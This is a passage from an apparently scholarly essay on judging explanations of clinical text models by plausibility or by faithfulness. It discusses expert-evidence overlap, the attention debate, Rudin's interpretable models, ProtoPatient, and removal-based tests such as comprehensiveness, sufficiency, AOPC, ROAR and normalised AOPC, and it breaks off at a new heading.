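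All of these problems occur in practice. The marks in MDACE are incomplete and occasionally strange. For a history of smoking, one coder marked only "in the distant past", which would not justify the code alone. The model matters too. Edin and colleagues kept the explanation methods the same but trained the coding model in three ways designed to make it ignore irrelevant words. Two of the three raised the overlap with expert evidence for most explanation methods. The explanation method also made a difference, since AttInGrad, which combines attention with gradients, beat the others on every model they trained.

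Predictions of outcomes are harder still, because there is usually no single passage for experts to mark. Researchers can instead ask clinicians which factors ought to matter and compare their list with the model's. Brankovic, Huang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR*, for models that used tables of patient data instead of notes. One task was to predict whether a child would return to hospital within 30 days. Senior health administrators had suggested factors including earlier admissions, emergency visits, age and socioeconomic status. A logistic regression had only one of the experts' factors among its top five, while lists produced by SHAP and by a method for neural networks each had at least three.

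The result surprised the researchers, because doctors accept regression more readily than other models. But it doesn't show that the relationships the regression learned were less medically sound. Children with many earlier admissions probably also have many emergency visits, so a model can use one factor and drop the other without losing much accuracy. Brankovic and colleagues list such dependence between factors as one cause of disagreement. The regression and the neural network were also different models, so their lists could differ even if each explanation was perfectly faithful to its model.

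The second task was to predict which adults on a ward would deteriorate within eight hours. Experienced clinicians recognised the number of vital signs recorded as one of the important factors, because it indicates that a patient is already receiving more care. This factor is similar to the chaplain's visit, which also reflects what the staff already suspect. Experts might accept both factors if researchers ask what predicts deterioration, but reject them if researchers ask what causes it.

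### High scores without access to the model

A more basic problem is that an explainer can score highly using medical knowledge alone, without any information about how the model works, as GPT-4 did in Hou and Wang's survey. The description method came close to this in 2018 using only the official wording of each code. For the invented note, a program that always highlights breathing tubes and abnormal laboratory values would match any textbook, whatever parts of the note the model had used.

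Developers can also train a model to score well on agreement. Cheng and colleagues added a training penalty that grew as the model's attention weights moved away from the coders' marks. After training on 181 annotated charts, the model's token F1 for evidence rose from 32.0 to 36.2, while its F1 for the codes stayed at about 58. The highlighted evidence may be no less faithful than before, because attention is part of how this model calculates its answer.

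It does weaken the argument about shortcuts, though. A strange highlight can reveal a shortcut only if the explanation method highlights strange words when the model uses them. The more developers select or train explanations to agree with experts, the less likely "chaplain visited" is to be highlighted, even if the model still depends on it. Checking for agreement is therefore more useful for spotting possible problems than as a goal when developing explanations.

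### When the passage matters more than the model's reasons

Defenders of this standard can reply that a person reviewing codes has to decide whether the note supports the code, and doesn't need to know the model's reasons to do that. If a physician's note records a diagnosis of endocarditis, it supports the code for endocarditis even if the model was responding to the name of an antibiotic. A text search that found the same sentence would be just as useful to the reviewer.

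Some recent systems are designed to work this way. *KREL* (2026) first finds passages that might support a code. A language model then compares the candidate codes with those passages and the full note, and labels each code as supported, possible or not supported. The passages are used to test each code, and the reason the system proposed it matters little. The system keeps both supported and possible codes, so a human reviewer would still have decisions to make.

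This reply is convincing for billing codes, provided that the reviewer also sees evidence against the code. A clinician may suspect pneumonia on the first day and rule it out on the third. A highlight on the first day's entry could then match what a coder considers relevant and still support a wrong bill. There is also little direct evidence that highlights improve coders' work. Kim and colleagues did not compare the speed or accuracy of coders with and without them.

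The reply is much weaker for predicted risks. A doctor can confirm from the note that the lactate level was 6.1, but can't confirm from it that a predicted 0.82 risk of death is correct. To judge that prediction, the doctor needs to know whether the model used the lactate value.

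## The case for faithfulness to the model

When a system highlights "lactate 6.1" beside a risk of 0.82, the highlight means that this value raised the model's estimate. That claim is false if the software deleted the number before passing the note to the model, even though the patient's lactate was 6.1 and a high lactate is a bad sign.

People who judge explanations by faithfulness care whether such claims are true, so they can't choose between explanations A and B of the invented note just by reading them. If deleting the chaplain's visit lowers the predicted risk and deleting the lactate value changes nothing, B is the better explanation, even if it looks odd.

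### Shortcuts that accuracy figures miss

According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), test data often contain the same misleading patterns as the training data, so a model that relies on a shortcut still scores well. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reports that a neural network reading X-rays was picking up on the word "portable" in the image. The word describes the equipment, but it can help predict disease because hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients too ill to move. An explanation that highlighted the lungs would have satisfied a radiologist but hidden the problem.

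Developers could also catch a shortcut by testing the model at a second hospital, where its accuracy might drop. A faithful explanation would show them which word caused the drop, which they couldn't learn from the accuracy alone.

Shortcuts can also mislead doctors when they treat patients. A doctor who believes the 0.82 came from the lactate value may treat it as a second opinion on the patient's condition. If it came from the chaplain's visit, the score mostly reflects what the staff already feared, and the doctor is counting the same evidence twice.

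### Why a reader's opinion can't measure faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers must measure faithfulness separately from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Their worst case is a plausible but unfaithful explanation, such as one that leads a judge to believe a false account of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

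They argue against using human ratings because people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. If they already understood the model, they wouldn't need the explanation. A rating can therefore only measure plausibility, even when the rater is an expert. A cardiologist knows which findings should raise a patient's risk, but that doesn't tell them which findings raised this model's estimate. The gap between plausibility and faithfulness can be wide in language models. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) and *Walk the Talk?* (2025) both report models citing patient details that had little effect on their answers to medical questions.

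Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out comparing explanations with correct answers supplied by people. A faithful method must explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and a mistake, such as a wrongly predicted code in MDACE, has no correct evidence to compare the explanation with.

They also reject the test of whether explanations help people make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, follow the model more often when it was right, and perform better. Yet every highlight would misrepresent what the model used. Anyone who judges explanations by appropriate reliance alone would have to approve this system. Its highlights would be useful only as a disguised warning that the prediction is probably wrong, and a hospital would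 do better to display that warning openly.

Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs, and to ask whether that is enough for the purpose. They don't require perfect faithfulness, because an explanation loses information by simplifying the model, and a critic can always find some input where it fails. A method might be faithful enough for explaining predicted diabetes codes but useless for explaining predicted deaths. They leave developing the measure as a challenge for the field.

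### The dispute over attention weights

In the late 2010s many researchers, including the team behind the CAML coding model, presented attention weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether this was justified. They trained networks on about ten language tasks, two of which used MIMIC discharge summaries to detect a diabetes code and to tell chronic from acute anemia. They then changed only the attention weights in the trained networks.

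First they randomly shuffled the weights 100 times for each text. Then they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the replacement weights emphasised "was", and the output was 0.01 both times. Results like this were common. If two very different sets of weights give the same prediction, it is hard to say that either set explains it.

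Patients predicted to have diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the weights for these patients changed the output a lot, probably because a few words are nearly enough to show that a patient has diabetes. For patients predicted not to have diabetes, very different weights usually left the output unchanged, which makes sense because no particular part of a note shows that a disease is absent.

Jain and Wallace also ranked words by attention and by other measures of importance, such as gradients. On the two hospital tasks, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was between 0.38 and 0.47, where 1 means identical rankings. For a simpler network that didn't mix information between words, it was between 0.68 and 0.81. They suspect that mixing lowers the correlation, because by the time the network assigns a weight to a position, the vector there already contains information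 from the surrounding words. They acknowledge that gradients aren't a definitive measure of importance either.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained model had produced Jain and Wallace's replacement weights. A network calculates its weights from the text, using parts trained together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained new networks to give the same predictions as the original while attending to different words. They also gave each network's weights to a much simpler model that looks at words one at a time, to test whether the weights helped it make predictions. The F1 scores on the hospital tasks were as follows.

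| Model | Diabetes | Anemia |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.775 | 0.938 |
| Same design, with equal weight on every position | 0.706 | 0.899 |
| Network retrained to attend differently | 0.775 | 0.942 |
| Simple model with equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Simple model with the original network's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Simple model with a retrained network's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 |

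The third row supports Jain and Wallace. Networks with clearly different attention can predict just as well, although their weights were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace constructed. The diabetes results in the last two rows support attention as an explanation, because the original weights helped the simple model far more than the retrained network's weights did. Ordinary training seems to have put weight on words that matter for the task. But the anemia results show no such difference. The diabetes comparison is also a little unfair, since the weights in the last row came from a network that Wiegreffe and Pinter had pushed further from the original, and that network's own score had fallen to 0.690.

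So Wiegreffe and Pinter's paper corrects the first paper without refuting it. They conclude that attention can still provide plausible explanations, but that their results should concern anyone who treats it as the only faithful explanation of a prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that using the retrained networks as evidence against attention assumes that two models with the same predictions reach them in the same way, which may not be true. If a discharge summary mentions both insulin and a diagnosis of diabetes, one network could rely on the drug and another on the diagnosis, so the correct highlights would differ. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) similarly argues that researchers can't tell a misleading explanation from a legitimate alternative without knowing which explanations are reasonable for the data.

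The result may not hold for every task either. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the retraining method on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the method failed to produce different weights. Even so, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why language models disobey instructions to avoid a word, still treats attention as a sign of where information is routed, not of whether the model uses it.

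### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin thinks researchers should stop explaining opaque models after the fact, at least for high-stakes decisions, and build models that people can understand directly. Her main argument is that a separate explanation must be wrong about the model on some inputs, because an explanation that matched it on every input could replace it. If the explanation matches the model 90% of the time, the doctor doesn't know which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

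An explanation can match a model's outputs and still be unfaithful to it, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so the simple model could have matched COMPAS's outputs well even if COMPAS never used race directly.

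The same problem affects an explanation method for ICD coding. Wood-Doughty and colleagues trained 8,922 simple linear models, one per code, to imitate the outputs of DR-CAML, a variant of the neural coding model CAML. Each linear model gives every word a fixed weight, which serves as the explanation. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between the linear models' outputs and DR-CAML's on new notes, which was 0.79. This is good evidence that the linear models predict DR-CAML's outputs, but much weaker evidence that DR-CAML relies on the same words, because words in clinical notes tend to occur together. If "insulin" and "metformin" usually appear in the same notes, a linear model can put its weight on one while DR-CAML uses the other.

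Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest that a follower of Rudin could discard DR-CAML and assign the codes with the linear models, whose explanations would be faithful by design. This could make the coding much less accurate. Micro-F1 against the hospital's codes falls from 0.536 to 0.326, though part of the gap arises because the linear models' outputs aren't proper probabilities.

Rudin argues that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate. She reports that three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predict arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. But her claim is strongest for tables in which each column has a clear meaning, and clinical notes don't have that structure. In the 2021 study of admission notes, the simple word-count model scored about five points lower than the best neural network at predicting death. Closing that gap would take a better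 interpretable model.

One of Rudin's policy proposals would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A hospital could then decide whether the extra five points are worth having.

### What ProtoPatient gains

Van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2022), in *This Patient Looks Like That Patient*, cite Rudin's argument and try to build an interpretable model for clinical text. Their system, ProtoPatient, reads an admission note and scores 1,266 possible diagnoses. For each diagnosis it has learned a set of attention weights and a prototype, a vector that stands for a typical patient with that diagnosis. It uses the weights to average the word vectors in the note into a single vector v, then measures how far v lies from the prototype u:

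score = σ(−‖v − u‖)

Here ‖v − u‖ is the distance, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A note closer to the prototype gets a higher score. The distance can't be negative, so the score never exceeds 0.5 and is used to rank patients, not as a probability of disease.

To explain a diagnosis, ProtoPatient highlights the words with the largest weights and shows the training patient closest to the prototype. For a man hit by a bicycle, it matched "loss of consciousness for 6 minutes" with "loss of consciousness" in an earlier note about a brain haemorrhage. ProtoPatient uses the weights and the distance to the prototype to calculate its score, so a different model would produce different explanations, whereas Hou and Wang's similar patients played no part in the prediction.

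This design didn't reduce accuracy. On the usual scale, where 50 is guessing, ProtoPatient averaged 86.9 across the diagnoses, while PubMedBERT, the standard network it starts from, averaged 83.5. On notes from another dataset, the scores were 87.4 and 82.1. The prototypes may not explain the improvement, because a version of ProtoPatient with PubMedBERT's longer vectors scored only 83.6. Still, ProtoPatient is a good counterexample from clinical text to the idea that interpretability always reduces accuracy.

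Two doctors also reviewed its output for 20 patients. They judged 21 of 23 prototype patients typical of the diagnosis and found 17 helpful. They rated the highlights as mostly relevant for 150 of the 203 diagnoses they examined, including 78 of the 88 that the model predicted correctly and 50 of the 71 that it predicted wrongly. Some of these apparent errors may be diagnoses that the hospital forgot to code. Even so, a doctor who accepted every prediction with sensible highlights would have accepted most of the wrong ones.

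### What ProtoPatient still has to prove

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that researchers should test as strictly as any other explanation. Van Aken and colleagues ran such a test for three diagnoses by masking the highlighted words in steps and measuring how fast accuracy fell. Accuracy fell faster for ProtoPatient than for PubMedBERT with highlights from LIME and three other methods, and they take this as proof that ProtoPatient's highlights are more faithful.

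But the comparison changed the model as well as the highlights. ProtoPatient may simply be more sensitive to missing words than PubMedBERT. It would be fairer to apply LIME and the other methods to ProtoPatient and check whether its own highlights still did better.

What the doctor sees also differs from what ProtoPatient calculates. Its word vectors come from a transformer, which mixes information between positions, so the vector at "hypotension" could carry information about the chaplain's visit while the display would highlight only "hypotension". The screen also shows the training patient whose vector is nearest to the prototype, rather than the prototype itself. Each diagnosis has a single prototype, so the system would find the same nearest patient for everyone with that diagnosis, whatever their symptoms.

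The doctor also has to assume that two notes close together in the model's vector space are medically similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this assumption on ProtoPNet, the image model that inspired ProtoPatient. They trained it to recognise bird species after compressing the images of half the species, which left faint traces that people barely notice. When they showed it uncompressed images of those species, the similarity scores dropped sharply. The model had been relying on the compression traces, while its explanation pointed to parts of the bird. *This actually looks like that* (2024) adds that the cropped patch ProtoPNet displays doesn't match the area of the image that the model used. Nobody has shown that ProtoPatient has the same fault, but it could rely on a hospital's note templates in the same way, and the matching phrases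 on the doctor's screen wouldn't reveal it.

### Testing without a known true explanation

Critics of this standard can object that nobody knows the true explanation of a neural network's prediction, so an explanation can't be checked against it. An expert's marks on the text at least provide something fixed to compare it with.

*Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025) divides an explanation into evidence, which is information taken from the model, and an interpretation, which is the meaning people give to it. For example, an attention weight of 0.4 on "lactate" is evidence, and "lactate was important to this prediction" is an interpretation. The paper treats an interpretation as a scientific hypothesis that has to be testable. Only the interpretation can be unfaithful, because the weight is just a number in the calculation.

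Scientists often test hypotheses without knowing the answer in advance, and researchers can test a model's explanation the same way. If lactate was important to the model's output, removing it from the text should change that output. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends testing written reasoning similarly, with a separate experiment that alters the input, instead of scoring how good the reasoning looks.

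These tests also rest on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg note that highlights treat each part of the text as if it contributed independently. The earlier example of "septic" and "hypotensive" breaks this assumption, since each word raised the risk more when the other was present. A test can therefore show that a claim about the model is false more easily than it can prove the claim true. Rizzo and colleagues write that research has "disproved" the usual reading of attention weights, but Wiegreffe and Pinter's results don't support a conclusion that final.

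### Faithful explanations that nobody can read

A complete list of DR-CAML's parameters would be a perfectly faithful description of the model, but it would contain more than six million numbers. Wood-Doughty and colleagues accept that an explanation usually can't be both complete and concise. Rizzo and colleagues have no doubts about the faithfulness of a simple linear model's weights, but they point out that someone without training may not understand even these.

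This is a strong objection to using faithfulness as the only standard. Rizzo and colleagues respond that plausibility is important but not indispensable. They say designers should first find an interpretation that is true of the model, whether or not it fits human intuition, and then present it in a form the user can follow. In the invented note, designers would establish that the chaplain's visit raised the estimate and then say so in plain words, without replacing the visit with something more medical.

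Their attempt to quantify this is less convincing. They suggest multiplying, for each step of the model's calculation, how faithful the interpretation is by how much of the step the evidence covers, then adding up the results to score the explanation. For attention, they would measure coverage as the attention layer's share of the model's parameters. A small layer can have a large effect on the output, so this share is a poor measure of influence. They also don't provide a way to measure how faithful the interpretation of each step is.

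### Faithful explanations of bad models

Developers who discover that a model relies on chaplain visits still have to make it safe to use. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes four steps, in which developers reveal the shortcut, work out how the model represents it, change the model so that it no longer uses the shortcut, and test the model again. A faithful explanation helps with the first step and can help to check the last. An unfaithful explanation can keep developers from starting at all, because they won't look for a fault that the highlights hide.

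Clinicians benefit less. A doctor on shift can't retrain the model, and seeing "chaplain visited" on the screen doesn't help them decide how to treat the patient. It does give them a reason to ignore the model's output of 0.82 and check the lactate.

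## How removing text tests faithfulness, and where the test fails

To test whether the mention of the chaplain's visit drove the model's output of 0.82, developers can delete it from the note and run the model again, which researchers call ablation. This works on any model that returns a number, including one that a hospital rents and can't inspect. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) set out the two scores that have since become standard for text. They called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question, and it remains one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists removal tests among several measures that are not equivalent.

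### The test step by step

The evaluator records the model's output f(x) for the full note x. An attribution method then ranks the words, and the top ones become the highlights r. The evaluator runs the model twice more, once on the note without the highlighted words and once on the highlighted words alone, and compares the outputs:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

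For a faithful explanation, the comprehensiveness score should be high, because removing the words that drove the model's output should lower that output. The sufficiency score should be low, because a low score means the highlighted words were enough to reproduce most of the output.

For the invented note, where the model estimated the risk of death at 0.82, the results might be as follows.

| Explanation | Output without these words | Output with only these words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
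|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "intubated", "lactate 6.1" | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| B: "chaplain visited", "family meeting" | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.12 |

Explanation B does better on both scores, so the medically sensible explanation is less faithful to the model. Removing the breathing tube and the lactate from the note barely changes the estimated risk, while removing the chaplain and the family meeting halves it.

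Even the 0.08 drop for explanation A may overstate its faithfulness. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) count an explanation as faithful only if masking its words hurts the model's predictions more than masking random words. If masking four random words in this note typically lowered the output by 0.07, explanation A would be hardly better than chance.

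The scores also depend on how many words the evaluator highlights. To avoid choosing one number, evaluators average over several. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) uses the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The fullest version removes one word at a time until none are left and averages the falls. This average is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

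AOPC = (1/N) × Σ_i [f(x) − f(x without the first i words in the ranking)]

Here N is the number of words and i runs from 1 to N. Removing the highest-ranked words first gives a comprehensiveness score. Removing the lowest-ranked words first gives a sufficiency score, since the remaining words should preserve the output for as long as possible. Researchers can apply the same procedure to the facts that a language model cites in its written reasons.

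### Cut-up notes are unlike the training data

A model trained on whole notes probably had no examples with half the words missing in its training data. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution. The usual objection to removal tests is that the output may fall because the text is unlike the training data, even if the missing words were unimportant.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection needs a better argument, because removing the words did change the trained model's output, however odd the remaining text looks. They worry instead that the change partly reflects chance. Suppose a model learns to label single words as positive or negative, and an evaluator replaces a word with a mask token, a special symbol for a blank. The mask token never appeared in the training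 data, so the model's output for it depends largely on accidents, such as the random numbers that the network started from. Two models that learned the same lessons from the same data could therefore get different comprehensiveness scores, even though people expect the score to reflect what a model has learned.

Broken text is a problem if the gaps themselves affect the model's output, not merely because people find it unreadable. In the kidney-stone study, which predicted long hospital stays, one altered note had lost the words "kidney", "chest" and "troponin" but still got a probability of 0.778. Miok and colleagues regard this as a fundamental flaw in methods that alter the text. But the note still contained "diabetes" and "nitroglycerin", so a high score would be expected if the model had learned to associate those words with long stays. The gaps may also have raised the score, which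 doesn't separate the two effects.

This problem affects sufficiency most, because the test removes most of the note. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports a sufficiency of −0.124 for one explanation method on clinical triage texts, meaning that the highlighted words alone produced a higher probability than the full text. The paper concludes that neutral sentences had lowered the model's certainty. That may be right, but a bare list of alarming words is also an unusual input, which could itself have raised the probability.

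### Repeated findings and words that work together

Clinical notes often repeat information. Suppose a note mentions metastatic cancer in the medical history and again in the assessment, and a model estimates the risk of death at 0.60. Deleting either mention leaves the output at 0.60, but deleting both lowers it to 0.25. An explanation that highlights only the first mention has a comprehensiveness of 0, so it looks worthless by this measure, although the cancer accounts for more than half of the estimated risk. By contrast, if the first mention alone produces an output of 0.55, the explanation's sufficiency is 0.05, which is excellent.

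Real coding models show a similar pattern. Li and colleagues ran both tests on discharge summaries for three ICD coding models, using attention weights to choose the highlights. They measured the fall in precision, the share of each model's top five or eight codes that were correct. PLM-ICD, a transformer, did well with only its 200 most-attended tokens, about 11–16% of the text. Its precision fell by 10% on the 50 most common codes and by 25% on the full set. Yet removing its top tokens reduced its precision less than removing LAAT's top tokens reduced the precision of LAAT, a coding model without a transformer. On the MIMIC-III data, PLM-ICD lost less precision than even CAML, the 2018 model.

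Li and colleagues suggest that PLM-ICD is good at extracting what it needs from the rest of the note. Repetition in the note would make the highlights enough for a prediction but not necessary. Another possibility is that attention picks out only some of the words PLM-ICD uses. Precision can also miss a drop in a code's probability, because a code that falls from 0.95 to 0.60 may stay in the top eight.

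The same 200-token highlights matched the experts' marks poorly. The best of the three models got a token F1 of 8.8 out of 100, even when position was ignored, while passages chosen by the language model Gemini 2-Flash got 37.3. Gemini saw the note and the code but had no access to the coding model. Much of this gap comes from the length of the highlights, because the experts marked only about 13 tokens per code. A 200-token highlight would get a low F1 even if it contained all of them.

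Interactions between words cause a different error. In the earlier example, "septic" and "hypotensive" together raised the risk from 0.10 to 0.60. Deleting "septic" lowers the output by 0.40, and deleting "hypotensive" lowers it by 0.30. These drops add up to 0.70, but deleting both words lowers the output by only 0.50. Removing words one at a time therefore counts some influence twice when words depend on each other. It also misses influence when words repeat each other.

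### What to put in place of the missing words

An evaluator can remove a word by deleting it, replacing it with a mask token, or setting its vector to zeros. Hase and colleagues compared five such options by removing the same random words with each and measuring how far accuracy fell. It fell relatively little with the mask token and with a setting that hides the words from the network's attention layers. On short film reviews, zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than the mask token did, a difference due entirely to the replacement, since the missing words were the same.

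The choice of blank can also favour some explanation methods over others. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) notes that if evaluators use a padding token, methods that highlight words far from it in the model's vector space have an advantage. The triage paper's −0.124 shrank to −0.028 when mask tokens replaced the removed words. In MIMIC, even an obvious blank may carry meaning, because the notes already have underscores in place of names.

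*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a softer version of the test, which blanks out part of each word's vector at random. To measure comprehensiveness, it blanks out more of the vector for words with higher importance scores. Removing only part of each vector keeps the altered text closer to the original, but it requires access to the model's internals, and ordinary training still never produces half-erased vectors.

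The test also favours methods that themselves work by removing words, because it rewards what they look for. Hase and colleagues searched for the best score directly, trying up to about 1,000 random sets of highlights for each text and keeping the set that scored highest. This random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Anyone with enough computing time can therefore produce highlights with excellent scores, and on an ordinary model some of those scores will come from the model reacting oddly to text with words missing.

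### Why scores from different models can't be compared

Developers often want to know which of two models has the more faithful explanations. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) show in *Normalized AOPC* that AOPC is unsuitable for this comparison, because the best and worst possible scores differ from model to model.

They start with two simple models that each take four words and output 1.0. The first adds up word values of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second adds up 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Because each model only adds these values, the correct ranking of its words is known. Removing the first model's words in the correct order lowers its output by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second model, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations rank the words perfectly, but the second scores higher because its model relies mostly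 on one word.

Repetition and interaction between words also change the scores an explanation can reach. Edin and colleagues built a model that needs only one word from each of two pairs, as in the example of the note that mentions cancer twice. No ranking of the words can score above 0.60 on comprehensiveness for this model. When the model needs both words of a pair, the best possible score is 0.925.

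Trained networks differ just as much. On short restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the highest achievable score averaged about 0.3 for one network and 0.8 for another. An AOPC of 0.25 is close to the best possible for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score between the limits for that model and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

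If the lower limit were 0.05 for both networks, the score of 0.25 would become 0.80 for the first and 0.27 for the second.

They then checked how much rescaling changed the rankings in five datasets. The table gives rank correlations between the rankings before and after rescaling, where 1 means no change and 0 means no relation.

| Dataset | Ranking of models, comprehensiveness | Ranking of models, sufficiency | Ranking of explanation methods, comprehensiveness | Ranking of explanation methods, sufficiency |
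|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News articles | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Rankings of explanation methods for the same model mostly stayed the same. Rankings of models changed more, except for sufficiency on SNLI, and the comprehensiveness ranking on news articles kept little of its original order. Evaluators can therefore use plain AOPC with some confidence to choose between LIME and gradients for one coding model, but not to decide whether that model is easier to explain than another. This is a second reason to doubt the comparison that favoured ProtoPatient's highlights, and it also applies to the comparison of PLM-ICD with LAAT and CAML.

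Edin and colleagues did not test clinical notes, where computing time would be a problem. Finding the exact limits means trying every possible order of removal, which is feasible only for very short texts. Their approximate search took about ten minutes for a 512-token text on a high-end graphics processor, and the number of model runs grows with the square of the length. At that rate, a discharge summary of 1,700 tokens would take nearly two hours for a single code. Edin and colleagues suspect that rescaling matters less for long texts, where most words have no effect, but some datasets, such as the news articles, need a far larger search.

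### A removal test on kidney-stone patients

Miok and colleagues worked with 467 discharge summaries and trained a transformer to predict whether each patient's stay was longer than the group's median. For 20 patients, they removed the ten words LIME ranked highest one by one and recorded the model's confidence, then did the same with random words.

Removing LIME's top one or two words usually cut the model's confidence sharply, but after three or four, further removals made little difference. Removing random words lowered confidence more gently and steadily. LIME's very top words therefore did better than chance, but a clinician who reads all ten may look for meaning in six or seven that hardly matter. Repetition could also explain some of the small effect of later removals, since a note about kidney stones may mention pain many times.

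The study also shows that a display can become more convincing without becoming more faithful. When the researchers filtered words such as "no" and symbols such as underscores out of LIME's top words, the list showed "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral", which a urologist would find more sensible. But the filter changed only the list, so if the model did respond to "no" or to underscores, the filtered list hides part of what drove its output. The removal curves don't show whether it did, because they don't separate trivial words from medical ones. A direct test would delete only the trivial words and rerun the model.

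Miok and colleagues add that LIME can highlight different words each time it runs, because it alters the note at random. This inconsistency would be a serious fault when explaining predictions from a patient's record. They infer it from how LIME works and did not repeat the runs to measure it.

### Retraining after removal

One fix is to train a model on texts that have the same kind of gaps. In ROAR (remove and retrain), evaluators delete the top-ranked words from every training text, train a new model on what is left and measure its accuracy. If accuracy drops sharply, the deleted words contained information needed for the task.

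Retraining the model after removing text requires explanations for the whole training set and many rounds of training. Madsen and colleagues object that it also measures a different model from the one in use, and that the pattern of gaps can reveal the correct label. Repetition remains a problem. If the original model relied on the first mention of metastatic cancer, the new model can learn from the second, and a correct highlight of the first will look unimportant.

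In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues found that ROAR rated three gradient methods worse than random choice on images. They blame this partly on negative scores. The same could happen with clinical notes. For patients who died, the evaluator deletes words that count towards death and leaves words such as "stable", which count against it. For survivors, "stable" is deleted, so it remains only in the notes of patients who died. A new model can then learn that "stable" means death and predict very well, which makes the highlights look useless even though they were right.

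Cai and colleagues' alternative keeps the top-ranked features instead of removing them, and adjusts only the last layer of the original model. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is about 100 times faster than keeping the same features and retraining from scratch. It also stays closer to the model being explained. On small image datasets, the new test consistently ranked integrated gradients first, as they had expected from theory. They treat this as evidence that the test works, which is somewhat circular, because the test is meant to find out which method is best. The result was not guaranteed, though, since on one large transformer integrated gradients did about as badly as random choice. They did not try the test on text.

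### Training the model to accept gaps

Developers can instead prepare a model for the test during training. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each training text with most of the words removed at random. The models lost 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on average across six datasets and became much more robust to missing words.

Faithfulness scores were much worse with the specially trained models than with ordinary ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52 points to 36 (out of 100). On SNLI, random search's sufficiency, for which lower is better and zero is nominally perfect, rose from −1.5 to 15.4. Hase and colleagues argue that ordinary models give better scores because text with words removed easily pushes their outputs to 0 or 1. If so, the worse scores are more believable, and some published results overstate how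 faithful explanations are.

During training, Madsen and colleagues left half of the texts in each batch intact and masked the rest by varying amounts, from nothing to everything. Accuracy on intact text did not fall on any of 16 datasets, including the MIMIC-III diabetes and anemia tasks from the dispute over attention. Training took roughly twice as many rounds. They then tested statistically whether the model's internal values for masked texts resembled those it produced in training. For the faithfulness test, they masked the top-ranked words in steps and recalculated the ranking after each step, so that a second mention of cancer could move up once the first was masked.

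Most explanation methods beat random masking, but by very different margins. On film reviews, searching for the most damaging order in which to mask words scored 56.4, where 0 is no better than random. Masking words one at a time to see which mattered scored 51.6. Integrated gradients scored 31.8 and plain gradients 12.2. Multiplying each gradient by the word's vector scored −3.7, worse than random. The two best methods had some advantage because they find important words by masking, which is also how the test checks them. The comparison also favours methods that separate words counting for a prediction from words counting against it, which plain gradients can't do.

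Training the model on notes with gaps in the text is the most practical repair for a hospital that trains its own model, because the hospital then tests the same model it uses. It doesn't help with a finished model from a vendor. It may also make a model spread its reliance across several mentions of a finding, in which case the results show little about how an ordinary model would process the same note. The statistical check can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that an input is familiar.

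### Tests with a known answer

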